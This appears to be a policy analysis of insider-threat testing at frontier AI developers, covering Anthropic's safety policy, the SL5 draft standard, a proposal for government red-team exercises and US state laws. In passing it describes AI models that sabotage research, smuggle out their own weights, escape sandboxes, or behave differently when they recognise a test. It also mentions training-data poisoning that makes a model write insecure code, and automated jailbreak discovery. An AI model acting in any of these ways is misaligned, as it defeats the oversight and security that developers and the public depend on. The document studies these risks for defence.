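Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the strictest language about insiders is in the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes there that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that the controls should also bind the chief executive. These recommendations would apply once AI can replace a developer's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, which Anthropic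 (2026) considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises to require a strong safety argument along those lines if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For less capable models, it keeps the ASL-3 protections or better. The 2025 exclusion appears only in the changelog of the July text, so it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies. Neither column of the policy commits anyone to red teaming from an employee's position.

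### Plans, claims and results

Anthropic's public statements about insiders and testing differ in how much they prove.

| Date | Statement | What kind of statement it is | Does a test start inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Outside testers will simulate insider threats | Non-binding plan | Yes |
| August 2026 | Fewer accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data | Claim of completed work, without figures | No test |
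| August 2026 | Claude models have looked for weaknesses in the sealed environments where they run | Claim of completed tests, with few details | Yes, but with an AI model as the insider |
| October 2026 | AI will search records of development work for worrying behaviour by insiders | Goal for 1 January 2027 | No test |
| October 2026 | An automated system finds jailbreaks at least as well as outside experts | Result with figures | No |

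In the last row, Anthropic's goal of "World-class internal red-teaming" meant that the company did the testing itself, though a reader could easily mistake this for a test of insider threats. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the aim as getting past the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The red-teaming system equalled or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. This is useful evidence about misuse by customers, but not about an employee who wants to steal the weights.

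The claim about accounts comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Cutting standing access and blocking traffic would both make it harder for an insider to steal from the company. But outsiders can't tell how many people still have standing access. A drop from 300 people to 250, for example, would leave someone recruiting an insider with far more candidates than a drop to 20. The document includes no result from a test with a human insider.

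Anthropic wants to keep complete, central records of its critical AI development and have AI analyse them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". An automated analyst could read far more than a human team, but it could also raise so many false alarms that real thefts would be hard to find among them, as happened with the general detector in the ADAMS trial. Anthropic could measure this directly by inserting invented thefts into the records. The public roadmap doesn't mention such a test, though Anthropic has removed some security details from that version and gives the full text to all full-time employees.

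Anthropic had an unplanned test in spring 2026, when people misused access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to the models and used them for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took weights or customer data. The episode suggests that Anthropic responded quickly but was slow to detect the misuse, though contractors using a model through a stolen key is very different from a researcher copying its weights.

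Anthropic could include results from an insider test in its risk reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. The reports must describe the company's protections and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic may leave out details that would help an attacker, but it must disclose that it has done so, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a good result wouldn't show that the defences work.

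One of those procedures, relevant to coerced employees, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the official in charge of the policy. This means reports don't all have to pass through one manager, who could be compromised. But the channel is for breaches of the safety policy, so an administrator whose family is under threat might not think of using it.

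### What the other large developers say together

Each developer writes its own framework, so Anthropic's documents are no guide to practice at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has described security practices in general terms. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who runs the forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that penetration testing and red teaming are among the foundations of securing advanced AI. Meserole added that new AI capabilities don't demand new security practices.

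The testimony doesn't say where such tests should start, or whether any member has tested from an employee's account. It was a short overview for legislators, mostly about AI-assisted hacking, so the omission is weak evidence about what the companies do. The testimony does show that a developer can endorse "red teaming" without committing to any insider testing.

### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is more specific about staff than about testing. A non-profit task force wrote it to help developers withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, date its latest update to 4 June. Its contributors include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind. According to the draft, contributing doesn't imply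 endorsement, and no developer has to follow the standard. Current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The March version sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. People at the lowest two levels sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. Those at the third level also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth give notice of travel. People at the highest level have custody of the weights and face restrictions on what they may do after leaving the company. Only they may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

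The developer screens everyone before granting access, then again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. This is less frequent than RAND's six-month interval for people with sensitive access, although the draft adds continuous monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough. They list as an open question whether governments would have to help, such as by sharing information or creating new legal powers.

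*AI Security Priorities* proposes that a government AI security centre work with CISA and the intelligence agencies to tell developers how foreign states approach laboratory staff. It also proposes that developers set up their own clearance systems. Neither measure is a test, but testers could use information about real approaches to design recruitment scenarios instead of guessing.

The SL5 draft requires an insider threat programme and "exfiltration tests", which check whether data can leave. It doesn't specify how often to run the tests or who should play the attacker. An exfiltration test has to start inside, where the data is, but software that tries to send out a file every night could satisfy the wording without any employee taking part. The draft has no separate requirement for penetration testing. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware,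 and its authors plan to add controls from existing government standards later.

The draft also calls AI models that might sabotage research or smuggle out their own weights "a distinct form of insider threat". Many defences against spies would also hinder such a model, and the March version adds none designed specifically for it. Testing this insider is easier in one respect, because testers can use the model itself. Anthropic has asked its models to find weaknesses in the sealed environments where it trains and evaluates them, and nobody had to imitate the model's skills or lend it an account. A company can also repeat the test hundreds of times without deceiving any staff. But the model may recognise the test and behave differently, and escaping when told to doesn't show whether it would try unprompted.

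### A proposal for government exercises

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the US government organise red team exercises at leading developers. They are concerned more with tampering than with theft. For example, an attacker might plant false training data so that a model writes insecure code for certain users. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure.

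Under the proposal, teams from the intelligence agencies would try to get into a developer's training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private firms that specialise in attacking AI would then start with "various levels of access" and try to corrupt a model, using a copy of the training system so that a mistake doesn't ruin a real one. This second exercise is an assumed-breach test, and it covers part of the insider problem because it would show what someone with an engineer's access could do to a model. The published plan lists insider access as one way for an attacker to get in, but it doesn't include a cooperating employee, a bribe or a threat.

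Banerjee and Aarne divide the exercises because few teams are good at both intrusion and attacks on AI. The drawback is that no single team carries out the whole attack. If the first team sets off an alarm while getting in, the second team's test won't show whether the defenders would have used that warning to stop the tampering.

The private firms would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, and lose some of these advantages in each later round. In European bank tests, testers instead receive more help as they need it. Removing advantages can show how much access an attacker needs, but only if new testers take over between rounds, since people who have studied the defences can't forget them.

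The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The results would be classified, and participants would receive anonymised lessons from them. This would protect the developers, but the public would learn little, as with the compulsory tests of European banks.

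### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that mainly require leading AI developers to publish information, report and submit to audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

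Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could ask for proof of an insider test that a developer had promised in its framework, but may have nothing to ask for if the framework promises no such test.

None of these duties requires a developer to undergo a simulated attack, from inside or outside. DORA does require many large European financial firms to undergo a red team exercise overseen by an authority, though the exercise doesn't have to include an insider scenario.
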